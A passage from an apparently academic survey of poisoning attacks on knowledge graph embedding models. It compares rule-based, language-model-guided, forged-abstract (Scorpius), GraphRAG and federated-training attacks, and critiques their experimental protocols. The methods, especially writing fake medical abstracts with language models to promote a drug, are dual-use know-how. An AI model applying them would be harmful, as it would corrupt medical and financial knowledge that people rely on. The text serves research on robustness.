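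Abduction is reasoning backwards from an observation to facts that would explain it. Betz and colleagues define the best explanation as the one whose weakest rule has the highest confidence, but their attack only considers explanations that need a single rule. If one rule with confidence 0.76 yields the target directly, and two rules with confidences 0.90 and 0.85 yield it in two steps, the attack would use the single rule even though the two-step explanation is better by their definition.

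To add a fact, the attacker takes the same supporting fact, keeps the entity it shares with the target, and replaces the other with a random entity that has never appeared in that position with that relation. For example, (Karl, owns, Account42) could become (Karl, owns, Dublin) if nobody in the graph owns Dublin. Betz and colleagues call the result a senseless statement, and Zhao and colleagues criticise the method for producing ridiculous facts.

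### A fault in the 2021 test protocol

Betz and colleagues added their attack to the public code of Bhardwaj's group and found that the targets' MRR fell even when they skipped the attack. It fell because the program changed the list of known facts that it filters out of the ranking. After the attacker had chosen which triples to delete, the program removed those triples from the list, along with every test triple that wasn't a target.

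Suppose the training graph links Karl to Bob and the model ranks Bob above Joe. The filter normally removes Bob, so Joe ranks first. If the attacker selects (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) for deletion, the 2021 program puts Bob back in the list and Joe drops to second, although the model hasn't changed. An attacker could exploit this by looking for known answers that already outrank the target.

In Betz and colleagues' demonstration, the filter alone cut MRR from 1.00 to 0.76, and the full attack cut it to 0.62, so this part of the protocol caused nearly two thirds of the apparent damage. Along with the effect of retraining, the filter helps explain why random edits seemed to do so much harm on FB15k-237 in the 2021 experiments. The absolute MRR figures from those experiments therefore overstate the attacks' effect on that graph.

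The revised protocol leaves the filter unchanged after deletions and extends it with any added triples. Betz and colleagues also averaged each result over five runs, because they saw the older code's results vary substantially between runs.

### How the rules compare with white-box attacks

Betz and colleagues attacked ComplEx, DistMult and ConvE with one edit for each of 100 targets. They compared their attack with seven white-box attacks, the direct attack of 2019 and six based on similarity measures from 2021. The table gives the targets' MRR, which was 1 before the attacks. The white-box rows show the most damaging of the seven in each column, which favours the white-box side.

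| Edit | WN18RR: ComplEx | DistMult | ConvE | FB15k-237: ComplEx | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, retraining only | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.821 |
| Deletion, random near target | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| Deletion, best white-box | 0.272 | 0.237 | 0.174 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 |
| Deletion, AnyBURL | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.175 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
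| Addition, random near target | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.788 |
| Addition, best white-box | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.927 | 0.845 | 0.828 | 0.779 |
| Addition, AnyBURL | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.856 | 0.843 | 0.799 |

The deletions came within 0.01 of the best white-box attack in all six columns. On WN18RR, the additions beat every white-box attack. After the initial rule learning, choosing each edit took about 0.05 seconds. Betz and colleagues didn't test the attack on TransE, but Li and colleagues did when they reran it in 2025.

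Reversed facts probably explain most of the success on WN18RR. Betz and colleagues found that many of the dataset's targets follow from the rule behind the breakable example, since the training graph contains the same fact in reverse. The protocol favours such targets because it requires them to rank first in both directions. The successful attacks may therefore all delete the same triples, which would explain why their results are so close. Against ComplEx, five of the six similarity measures left MRR between 0.27 and 0.30. AnyBURL finds the reversed fact in the graph regardless of the victim model, so it also works against ConvE, where cosine similarity and distance between feature vectors left MRR at 0.98 and 0.96.

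FB15k-237 contains more alternative evidence for a prediction. If an attack deletes Sawashiro's birthplace, other rules can still derive her nationality from the fact that she is a Japanese voice actor or that she lives in Tokyo. Betz and colleagues found such backup evidence for many targets by attacking the same prediction several times in a row. Against ConvE, adding facts chosen with AnyBURL even did less damage than adding random ones.

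Betz and colleagues conclude that symbolic rules can partly explain the predictions of KGE models. On WN18RR, the evidence supports a narrow version of this claim, that the models rely heavily on reversed facts. On FB15k-237, deleting the supporting fact lowered MRR by only 0.04 to 0.05 more than retraining did. The effect is probably real, since it appears for all three models. But when a prediction survives the deletion, the experiment doesn't show whether the model never used the rule or used it but also had other evidence.

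### Rules from a neural network

Zhao and colleagues presented their attack at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, in July 2024. They have no target to reason backwards from, so they need rules that cover as many of the graph's relations as possible. They get these rules using NCRL, which Cheng, Ahmed and Sun (2023) introduced in *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*.

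NCRL also samples paths by random walks, but it trains a neural network to predict which relation directly links a path's two ends. The network shortens a long path by merging neighbouring relations, so a mother's mother becomes a grandmother, and a grandmother's son becomes an uncle. Finally, it assigns each relation a probability of being the conclusion, and this probability serves as the rule's confidence.

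NCRL's probabilities for all the relations add up to 1, so a higher confidence for one conclusion leaves less for others with the same premises. This makes confidence different from a success rate. Suppose that everyone born in a city has both the nationality and the citizenship of the country where the city lies. The rules that predict nationality and citizenship from birthplace would each have a confidence of 1 if it were measured by counting correct predictions, but NCRL could give them only about 0.5 each.

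### Which facts the untargeted deletions remove

For each relation, Zhao and colleagues take the 50 most confident rules that conclude it and ground them in the graph. A fact's contribution f to a rule is the rule's confidence if the fact is the conclusion of one of its groundings, and zero otherwise. The fact's influence pools these contributions over all the selected rules:

F(h, r, t) = Pool[f((h, r, t), rule)]

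Pooling can take the average or the maximum, and the choice affects the ranking. Suppose three rules with confidence 0.5 conclude one fact and a single rule with confidence 0.9 concludes another. The average ranks the first fact higher, since its contributions sum to 1.5, while the maximum ranks the second higher. The attacker deletes the facts with the highest influence until the budget runs out.

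The paper's introduction describes the deletions differently, as triples that support the grounding of confident rules. That description seems to include premises, but the formula scores only conclusions. In the bank example, (Ann, affiliated_with, Joe) would score 0.75, while (Ann, owns, Account7) would score nothing unless it were the conclusion of another rule. The introduction's example fits the formula, because the deleted triple, (Zoe Saldana, bornIn, USA), is the conclusion of a rule about people born in a place that lies in a larger place.

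Targeting a rule's conclusions makes sense if the aim is to hide the rule from a learner. Deleting the conclusion (Ann, affiliated_with, Joe) leaves four groundings, of which only two have conclusions in the graph, so the rule's confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Deleting (Ann, owns, Account7) removes the whole grounding, so confidence falls only to about 0.67.

The drawback is that the attack deletes the facts that the rest of the graph implies most strongly, which are the easiest for a model to recover. It also leaves the premises for missing test facts in place, unless they are conclusions of other rules. AnyBURL's attack has to delete premises because its target isn't in the training graph. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their score with one that credits premises, so it is unclear which would do more damage.

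### Making false facts from corrupted rules

For additions, Zhao and colleagues take the ten rules with the lowest confidence for each relation. They replace the relation in one randomly chosen premise of each rule, then apply the corrupted rule to the graph and collect its conclusions as false facts. If "pays" became "opened_at", the bank rule would imply that people are affiliated with the branches where they opened their accounts.

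A careless swap produces a rule with no groundings. Replacing "located in" with "has job" in a rule about birthplaces would require something to be both a place and a person. The attack therefore picks the replacement relation r′ that most often occurs at the same entities as the original r:

cor(r → r′) = (entities with both r and r′) / (entities with r)

If 100 entities have a "pays" fact and 80 of them also have an "opened_at" fact, the correlation is 0.8. Against DistMult on WN18RR, adding facts this way lowered MRR from 0.393 to 0.244, while adding facts with randomly swapped relations gave an MRR of 0.399.

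The attacker adds false facts in the hope that the model will learn false rules from them. For example, James Cameron studied in the United States but was not born there. Adding the false fact that he was born there might lead a model to predict that people are born in the country where they study.

### Results for seven methods

Zhao and colleagues tested budgets of 5% to 25% of the training triples and report their main results at 10%, which is about 27,200 edits on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR. They attacked three classes of model. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx are fact-based, meaning they score each triple on its own. R-GCN and CompGCN use graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector partly from those of its neighbours. RNNLogic and NCRL learn rules and predict with them.

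The table gives MRR over all test triples. Each pair shows the result of random edits followed by that of the rule-based attack.

| Method | WN18RR: clean | Deletions | Additions | FB15k-237: clean | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.202 | 0.183 / 0.179 | 0.187 / 0.154 | 0.294 | 0.268 / 0.267 | 0.248 / 0.248 |
| DistMult | 0.393 | 0.355 / 0.334 | 0.396 / 0.244 | 0.254 | 0.235 / 0.231 | 0.257 / 0.239 |
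| ComplEx | 0.449 | 0.401 / 0.387 | 0.440 / 0.333 | 0.270 | 0.251 / 0.249 | 0.276 / 0.259 |
| R-GCN | 0.375 | 0.329 / 0.304 | 0.359 / 0.376 | 0.277 | 0.247 / 0.252 | 0.255 / 0.254 |
| CompGCN | 0.464 | 0.405 / 0.376 | 0.444 / 0.458 | 0.352 | 0.304 / 0.317 | 0.346 / 0.348 |
| RNNLogic | 0.464 | 0.403 / 0.329 | 0.441 / 0.394 | 0.331 | 0.292 / 0.250 | 0.332 / 0.324 |
| NCRL | 0.235 | 0.267 / 0.240 | 0.214 / 0.186 | 0.407 | 0.422 / 0.343 | 0.362 / 0.344 |

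On WN18RR, the rule-based deletions lowered MRR more than random deletions did for all seven methods. On FB15k-237, they did clearly more damage than random deletions only against the two methods that use rules. MRR differed by at most 0.004 for the three fact-based models, and random deletions did more damage to both graph neural networks. Zhao and colleagues emphasise Hits@10, by which their deletions were the most effective against every method on FB15k-237.

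Deletions hurt RNNLogic most. Its MRR on WN18RR fell by 29% according to the paper's table, but by 20.97% according to the text. NCRL's MRR on the same graph rose slightly after the rule-based deletions and more after random ones. An average over the two rule-based methods is therefore not very informative about either.

The NCRL results also need care because the attack, though black-box in form, used rules learned by NCRL itself. Deletions based on those rules lowered NCRL's Hits@10 on FB15k-237 from 54.1% to 48.4%, but when Zhao and colleagues extracted the rules with RNNLogic instead, deletions raised it to 56.1%. The attacker's choice of rule learner seems to matter when the victim is a rule learner too.

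Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding facts harms most methods less than deleting them, with TransE as the exception. Their results on FB15k-237 fit this by both MRR and Hits@10. On WN18RR, the exception by Hits@10 was NCRL, and TransE lost slightly more to deletions than to additions. On the same dataset, additions reduced MRR more than deletions did for TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and NCRL. DistMult's Hits@10 fell only from 52.9% to 47.7% after additions, so many of its correct answers probably lost first place but stayed in the top ten.

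To explain TransE's weakness on FB15k-237, Zhao and colleagues compared its relation vectors before and after the attack. Relations of the same kind, such as those about films, had less similar vectors after the attack. But random additions lowered TransE's MRR on this graph just as much, to 0.248, so TransE appears to be vulnerable to false facts in general.

### Targeted attacks in an untargeted test

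For comparison, Zhao and colleagues adapted the cosine and gradient attacks of 2021. On WN18RR, deletions chosen by either measure damaged six of the seven methods (all except NCRL) less than random deletions did. Zhao and colleagues see this as a clear limitation of targeted attacks.

The comparison puts those attacks at a disadvantage, though. Since the attacker can't see the test triples, Zhao and colleagues used random training triples as targets, and they computed every similarity with TransE, whichever model was under attack. Removing the support for a training triple does little when the triple itself stays in the graph. The result shows that these attacks don't transfer to a task they weren't designed for. The pattern also doesn't hold for additions, where both measures damaged most of the methods on WN18RR more than random edits did.

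In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues compared their additions with the composition attack, using the same number of edits and the test triples that TransE ranked in its top ten. On WN18RR, the composition attack lowered MRR from 0.415 to 0.397, and the additions based on corrupted rules lowered it to 0.370. In the original 2021 experiments, the composition attack had raised TransE's MRR. The untargeted attack lacks independent checks, and Li and colleagues left it out of their 2025 comparison partly because it isn't publicly available.

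### Is the untargeted attack more practical?

Targeted attacks can also work without access to the victim model, an advantage that Zhao and colleagues claim for their untargeted setting. AnyBURL's attack is one example. Betz and colleagues also argue that this setting is realistic, because someone who finds a way to alter the data may have only a vague idea of the methods that use it.

The other advantage is that the attacker needn't know the test triples. This helps against a recommender system but not in a case like Karl's, and it requires far more edits. Betz and colleagues changed 100 triples for 100 targets, whereas changing ten per cent of YAGO3-10's 1,079,040 training triples would take about 108,000 edits. Both attacks also require the attacker to read the graph to learn its rules, which is easy with Wikidata but unlikely to be possible with a bank's graph.

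An attacker who could make that many edits might not need the rules. On FB15k-237, random deletions lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.254 to 0.235, and rule-based deletions lowered it only slightly more, to 0.231. The method is worth the effort mainly on sparse graphs and against rule learners. A broad loss of accuracy is also easier to notice than a few wrong answers, because an operator who regularly tests the model on held-out triples would see its average score fall.

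The untargeted setting is more convincing as a way to study how models cope with poor data, which Zhao and colleagues also give as a motive. For that purpose, their results for random edits may be more relevant than those for rule-guided edits, because extraction errors aren't aimed at the facts that support confident rules. *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared random changes to the graph, to the training labels and to the model's parameters. Changing the labels did the most damage and changing the graph the least, but an attacker would need access to the training process to alter labels or parameters.

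## Using language models to choose the facts

A rule learner such as AnyBURL treats the entities in a graph as arbitrary symbols, so it would find the same rules in WN18RR if someone replaced every word with a number. A language model trained on ordinary text has learned that "feverish" and "pyrexia" both concern fever, and an attacker can use such knowledge to guess which facts support a prediction, without access to the victim model. *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained language model to compare facts. Li and colleagues call this method PLM-Attack. In their own method, LLMAtKGE, a language model picks a fact from a list and writes an explanation of its choice.

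### How PLM-Attack compares facts

A triple must be converted to text before a language model can process it. *KG-BERT* (2019) describes a common way to do this for BERT, an early pretrained language model. The method joins the names or descriptions of the head, relation and tail into one sequence, so BERT processes "Karl owns Account42" as a short sentence and its output depends on all three parts.

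*Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PLM-Attack, which encodes triples with a language model and selects influential neighbours of the target in the resulting vector space. This resembles the instance similarity method of Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021), except that the vectors come from a model unconnected to the victim instead of from the victim itself.

Text alone can miss how facts connect. For example, "Karl owns Account42" and "Account42 pays Joe" matter together because they form a path from Karl to Joe. To capture such connections, Yang and colleagues fine-tune the language model on sequences from random walks through the graph, such as "Karl owns Account42 pays Joe". After this training, the vector for a fact about Karl should also reflect what is a few steps away from him in the graph.

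### Narrowing the list of options

LLMAtKGE makes one edit per target. For a deletion, the options are the target's neighbouring facts, which on FB15k-237 can be too many to fit into a prompt. Long lists also make it harder for the language model to settle on one option. In one example from Li and colleagues, the target is (throbbing, derivationally related form, throb), and the model's reasoning alternates between two options and ends with "I'm not sure." One of those options is the target itself, which shouldn't be listed because a test triple isn't in the training graph and so can't be deleted.

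A filter shortens the list using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, which turns the target and each neighbouring fact into vectors. The filter keeps the facts with the highest cosine similarity to the target. On FB15k-237, DistMult's MRR after the attack was 0.70 when the filter kept five facts, 0.65 when it kept ten and 0.64 when it kept thirty. Random deletion lowered MRR to 0.66, which is more damage than the attack did with five facts kept. In a dense graph, the facts most similar to the target are apparently often not the ones the victim relies on.

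For an addition, the attacker replaces one entity in an influential fact, as in 2021, so the options are entities. LLMAtKGE considers entities up to three steps from the target's head and tail, leaves out their direct neighbours, and ranks the rest by three measures of centrality. PageRank estimates how often a random walker would visit an entity, betweenness counts how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and closeness is higher the shorter its average distance to the rest. The attack then merges the top entities from each ranking. Three lists of 30 with no overlap would give 90 entities, but the merged lists averaged 46 on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237. The rankings therefore overlap considerably, although Li and colleagues conclude from these averages that they overlap little.

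### Tuning the filter on the graph's links

Similarity between texts can be misleading. Li and colleagues give the example of "20th United States Congress", whose vector is closest to that of "21st United States Congress" rather than those of its members. To correct this, they fine-tune Llama to classify triples as true or false and give it extra input describing the graph around each entity.

This input starts with the entity vectors of a trained TransE model, stacked in a table H⁽⁰⁾. The attack then spreads them along the graph's links:

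H⁽ᵏ⁾ = Ã H⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

The matrix Ã has a nonzero entry for each pair of linked entities and for each entity paired with itself. Each nonzero entry is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two entities' link counts. Each multiplication by Ã mixes an entity's vector with those of its neighbours.

Suppose the graph is a chain from Karl to Account42 to Joe. The table follows one coordinate that starts at 1 for Joe and 0 for the others.

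| Multiplications | Karl | Account42 | Joe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

After two multiplications, Karl's vector includes some of Joe's, although no triple links Joe and Karl. This is the method's "high-order adjacency". Learned weights set how much each number of steps counts, and a small network turns the result into a prefix that Llama processes before the words of the triple.

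The propagation has no parameters to train, so the attacker computes it once in advance. Even so, the tuning took about three hours on WN18RR and eight on FB15k-237, using a machine with five GPUs. AnyBURL takes 100 seconds to learn its rules.

Li and colleagues report that tuning Llama helped in most cases, especially on WN18RR, though the gains were smaller against TransE. It isn't obvious that this training should help, because it teaches Llama to tell true triples from false ones, whereas the attacker wants to tell influential triples from unimportant ones. Labels for influence would require retraining the victim many times.

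### The question put to the model

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, makes the final choice. Prompted to act as an expert in attacks on knowledge graphs, it picks which fact to delete so that a model "such as ConvE" can no longer predict the target. The prompt includes a solved example before the numbered options, and some versions also describe the entities. The multiple-choice format stops the language model from proposing facts that aren't in the graph.

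In one published case, the target is (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia). Pyrexia is the medical word for fever, and the relation links words with a common derivation. The filter kept five facts.

| Option | Position before tuning | Position after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish) | 3 | 1 |
| (pyrectic, derivationally related form, pyrexia) | 1 | 2 |
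| (pyrexia, derivationally related form, pyrectic) | 2 | 3 |
| (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) | 4 | 4 |
| (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) | 5 | 5 |

Qwen chose to delete the reverse of the target triple, reasoning that the two directions reinforce each other. This reasoning is correct for DistMult, which gives both directions the same score. AnyBURL would probably delete the same fact, since its rule for this relation reverses the triple. On a target like this one, two language models and hours of tuning lead to the same deletion as a one-line rule. Cosine similarity between DistMult's own vectors would also select this fact.

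For the addition, Qwen replaced pyrexia with "unfitness", giving (unfitness, derivationally related form, feverish). Against DistMult, this is a symmetry attack with (feverish, derivationally related form, unfitness) as the decoy. However, the true reversed fact, (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish), stays in the graph and still supports pyrexia.

### What the comparison table supports

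Li and colleagues compared their attack with PLM-Attack, AnyBURL and two white-box attacks (direct attack and influence functions), using one edit per target. All targets ranked first before the attack. The white-box rows below show the result of the more damaging white-box attack in each column.

| Edit | WN18RR: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
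|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, random | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Deletion, white-box | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Deletion, AnyBURL | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Deletion, PLM-Attack | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Deletion, LLMAtKGE | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
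| Addition, random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Addition, white-box | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Addition, AnyBURL | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Addition, PLM-Attack | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Addition, LLMAtKGE | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The deletions on WN18RR worked very well against the three multiplicative models. DistMult's MRR fell to 0.21, compared with 0.29 under both AnyBURL and PLM-Attack. Only 14% of the targets still ranked first, and the average reciprocal rank of the others was about 0.08, roughly the value for twelfth place. Many symmetry additions had a much smaller effect, moving targets only to second place.

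The gap between 0.21 and 0.29 may come from targets without a reversed fact, since all three black-box attacks should find one where it exists. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't split the results by relation.

Against TransE, AnyBURL did much better, at 0.54 compared with 0.66. Li and colleagues suggest that the choices of Transformer language models are harder to transfer to an additive model such as TransE because Transformers compare vectors by dot product. A simpler possibility is that reversed facts support TransE less, because a fact and its reverse both fit well only if the relation's shift is close to zero.

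On FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE's deletions left DistMult at 0.65, almost the same as random deletions, while PLM-Attack did much better and left it at 0.57. PLM-Attack was also ahead on ComplEx, but LLMAtKGE was ahead on ConvE and TransE. LLMAtKGE never beat the better of the two white-box attacks, though it matched it on ConvE. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the graph's density and to the language models, which handle general facts less well than dictionary words.

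Additions remained weak attacks for every method. On FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE's additions did no more damage to DistMult than random ones. The clearest exceptions were ConvE on WN18RR, where MRR fell to 0.87 compared with 0.99 for random additions, and TransE on FB15k-237, where it fell to 0.65 compared with 0.74.

The paper concludes that LLMAtKGE consistently outperforms the strongest baselines. Measured by MRR, it beat PLM-Attack in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but it beat both PLM-Attack and AnyBURL in only eight and tied with AnyBURL in one more. The claim that it surpasses white-box attacks is also doubtful for ConvE on WN18RR, because influence functions left MRR at 0.86 in the paper's rerun but at 0.22 in the original experiments.

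### How far the attack is black-box

The term "black-box" covers several levels of access. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues distinguish attackers who know only the training graph from those who can also query the victim model for scores. They also class a reinforcement-learning attack by Banerjee and colleagues as black-box, although it chooses its edits by watching how the target's score changes.

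To pick an edit, LLMAtKGE needs only the graph, the entity descriptions and a TransE model that the attacker could train at home. The experiment also used the victim models' rankings, because Li and colleagues attacked only test triples that all four victims ranked first, which they say reduces randomness. An attacker like Karl already knows his target and wouldn't need this check, so I wouldn't count it as a leak in the attack itself.

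The selection restricts the results to facts that were easy for every model. The paper also doesn't state how many targets qualified, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are noise.

The choice of prompt is a more serious problem. The table gives MRR after deletions on WN18RR for four versions of the prompt.

| Solved example | Entity descriptions | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
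|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| No | Yes | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Yes | No | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

The main results for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE match the prompt with an example and no descriptions, while the result for TransE matches the prompt with both. Without the descriptions, TransE would have stayed at 0.73, the same as after random deletion. An attacker has to choose a prompt before seeing the damage, and finding the best one for each victim requires retraining that victim. However, using both components throughout would have weakened the attack on the other three models only slightly, raising their scores by 0.01 or 0.02. The number of options on FB15k-237 raises the same concern, because the paper compares the settings by the damage they did to the victims.

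The attack also requires meaningful names. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their language models probably absorbed much of WordNet's content during pretraining. A model that has never seen a bank's records would have no such knowledge of "Account42" in the bank's graph. Repeating the attack with arbitrary codes in place of names would show how much of its success depends on knowledge from pretraining.

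The later attack in *When Confidence Turns Against You* uses no language model. Memariani and colleagues sort the training triples by plausibility score, divide them into ten groups and corrupt a small share of one group at random, to lower accuracy over the whole test set. They assume that the attacker can query the victim model for scores, but their experiments simulate those scores with a separate KGE model. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) uses a language model to alter both the links and the text of graphs whose nodes carry text. The models it attacks process that text, whereas TransE and DistMult do not use entity names.

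### Explanations without a test

The written explanations are the main advantage Li and colleagues claim over earlier attacks, but they only show them in case studies. They don't measure whether the explanations are correct or whether they help anyone make a KGE model more robust.

Qwen's reasoning in the feverish case is open to doubt. It correctly took (hyperpyrexia, hypernym, pyrexia) to mean that hyperpyrexia is a kind of pyrexia, but then read (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) the other way round and suggested that this fact might be wrong. It argued for the addition on the grounds that "unfitness" has the adjective "unfit", so the victim might predict that word instead of "feverish". No victim in these experiments could make that prediction for that reason, because a KGE model has no information about adjectives or spelling. The false fact may still do damage by changing the victim's vectors.

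The explanation for the deletion is sound, but the prompt had already supplied it. The prompt includes a solved example for (telephone, verb group, call), with the reasoning that the reversed fact should be deleted because the two directions reinforce each other. As printed, the example gives the answer as option 3, although the reversed fact is option 1. Qwen's choice for feverish follows the example's reasoning rather than its option number.

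Testing the explanations would take only a few training runs. Experimenters could delete the first option for every target and retrain, then restore those facts and repeat the process for each remaining option. With five options, five runs would show whether the facts that Qwen rejected matter less than the one it chose. Qwen3-8B also lets users switch off its step-by-step reasoning, so a further run could show whether the reasoning affects the choice.

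## Poisoning through source texts, shared training and query systems

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can edit the graph, but most people who might want to change a KGE model's predictions can't. Other researchers study attacks that an outsider could plausibly carry out, such as publishing a paper whose contents software will add to a graph, joining the training of a shared model, or planting evidence that an analyst will later put into a query.

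### From a paper's abstract to a drug's rank

Software builds many biomedical graphs from published papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the group behind PLM-Attack) built one from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, a database of medical literature. The graph contains 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

The extraction works sentence by sentence. One program tags the names of drugs, genes and diseases. A parser then works out the grammar, and the extractor takes the shortest chain of words connecting two of the names. A stored table maps each chain to a relation. If a sentence states that a drug reduced the symptoms of a disease, the chain through "reduced" might map to "treatment", which gives the triple (drug, treatment, disease). When the abstracts imply different relations for the same two entities, the extractor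 keeps the majority relation.

This vote protects pairs that many papers discuss, but not pairs that no paper has linked before. In that case a single mention is the only vote, and the resulting triple looks the same as one with a thousand sources.

Yang and colleagues tested the two halves of this process separately before attacking the whole. To test the KGE models, they added one link between a drug and a disease directly to the graph, retrained DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, and ranked the drug against all the others for that disease. The share of promoted drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share in first place from 0.3% to 48.2%.

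These effects are much larger than those of most additions in earlier experiments, but the task is also easier because the attacker is promoting a false fact and may add that fact itself. When the added link is the treatment claim, the test mostly measures whether a model learns what is in its training data. Filtered ranking ruled out this shortcut for the decoy attacks of 2021, but someone promoting a drug has no reason to avoid it.

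To test the extraction, the researchers took 2,000 random drug–disease pairs with no link in the graph. For each pair, they copied a real abstract and swapped in the two names. Each of four extraction programs extracted a link from at least 30% of these crude fakes. The rate was still at least 20% after the researchers replaced 60% of the words at random, a change that would defeat a plagiarism check.

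The full attack, Scorpius, first selects a link to plant. It gives two scores to each possible link involving entities near the drug and the disease. An influence function estimates how much the link would help the target, and the KGE model's score indicates how plausible the link looks. Scorpius converts both scores into probabilities and multiplies them, so a link with 0.1 on each (product 0.01) ranks above one with 0.5 for influence and 0.01 for plausibility (product 0.005). The chosen link need not join the drug to the disease. In the paper's example, which targets the drug pregabalin and the disease pterygia (growths on the eye), the planted link connects pregabalin to the protein elastin. Language models then write an abstract that contains the link.

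According to Yang and colleagues, one such abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs. This figure appears to leave out drugs that started below the top 1,000, so it isn't comparable with the 64.3% for links added directly. The researchers also don't state in the main text how strict a defence they assumed for this figure. In their experiments, the attack worked well against a filter for suspicious links at low and medium strictness, but much less well at high strictness.

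Writing quality doesn't seem to limit the attack. Scorpius used GPT-3.5 by default, a model now several generations old, and still did nearly as well as adding the chosen link directly. A better language model would therefore improve the result little in this test, though it might help a forged paper get past reviewers.

A second version of the attack tries to promote a drug for all diseases at once. Its success metric is PageRank, which measures how well connected the drug is, so those results don't concern KGE models.

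Yang and colleagues also compared a graph built from bioRxiv, a server for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, with a Medline graph cut down to the same number of entities. The bioRxiv graph was easier to poison at all three levels of the filter. They attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers, but density could also be a reason. The bioRxiv graph came from a single year of preprints, while the Medline graph drew on millions of abstracts and probably had more links per entity. They describe matching the number of entities but not the number of links.

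More recent work on poisoned texts mostly attacks GraphRAG, in which a language model turns documents into a graph and answers questions from the parts it retrieves. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that changing 60 of 134,072 words cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50% by disrupting pronouns and other references that link mentions of the same entity. *KEPo* (2026) instead adds texts that present a false claim as a newer development of a true one. Very short texts worked less well because they didn't describe both claims fully enough to connect with the existing graph. GraphRAG shares the extraction step with Scorpius but has no KGE model that ranks candidates by their vectors, so the success rates of these attacks are weak evidence about link prediction.

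### Poisoning a model that several organisations train together

Banks that can't show each other their graphs can still train a KGE model together through federated training, in which each bank is a client and a server coordinates them. In the loop described by Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) in *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, each client trains on its own graph and sends its embeddings to the server. The server combines them and broadcasts the result, and each client updates its own copy before training again. In FedE, a widely used federated scheme, clients exchange only entity vectors and keep their triples and relation vectors local.

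Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, attack this exchange to make one victim client predict particular false facts. The attacker cannot read the victim's graph or add triples to it, but can influence the vectors the victim receives. Most of the attacks in earlier sections can change triples but not vectors.

Li and colleagues note that the method has a server-initiated and a client-initiated version. A malicious server receives each client's vectors separately and can send an altered set to the victim. A malicious client sees only the combined vectors, and the server mixes its uploads with those of the other clients.

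A TransE example shows the effect of this mixing. Suppose three banks place Karl at (0, 0) and Ann at (3, 0), and the victim's vector for affiliated_with is (1, 0). For the victim to predict that Karl is affiliated with Ann, Ann should be at (1, 0). A malicious server can send that position directly. If the server takes a plain average, a malicious client has to upload (−3, 0), because (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1. With ten banks, it would have to upload (−17, 0), which would be easy to spot. Either way, the victim's next round of local training will pull Ann back towards (3, 0), so a single altered update won't last.

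The attacker also needs to know whether the victim's graph contains the relations they want to target, but FedE keeps relations private. Zhou and colleagues' method therefore begins with an inference attack to find this out. The attacker then invents facts with those relations and trains their own KGE model, called a shadow model, to produce entity vectors that make these false triples plausible. The attacker sends updates based on these vectors and adjusts them from round to round, which Zhou and colleagues call dynamic poisoning.

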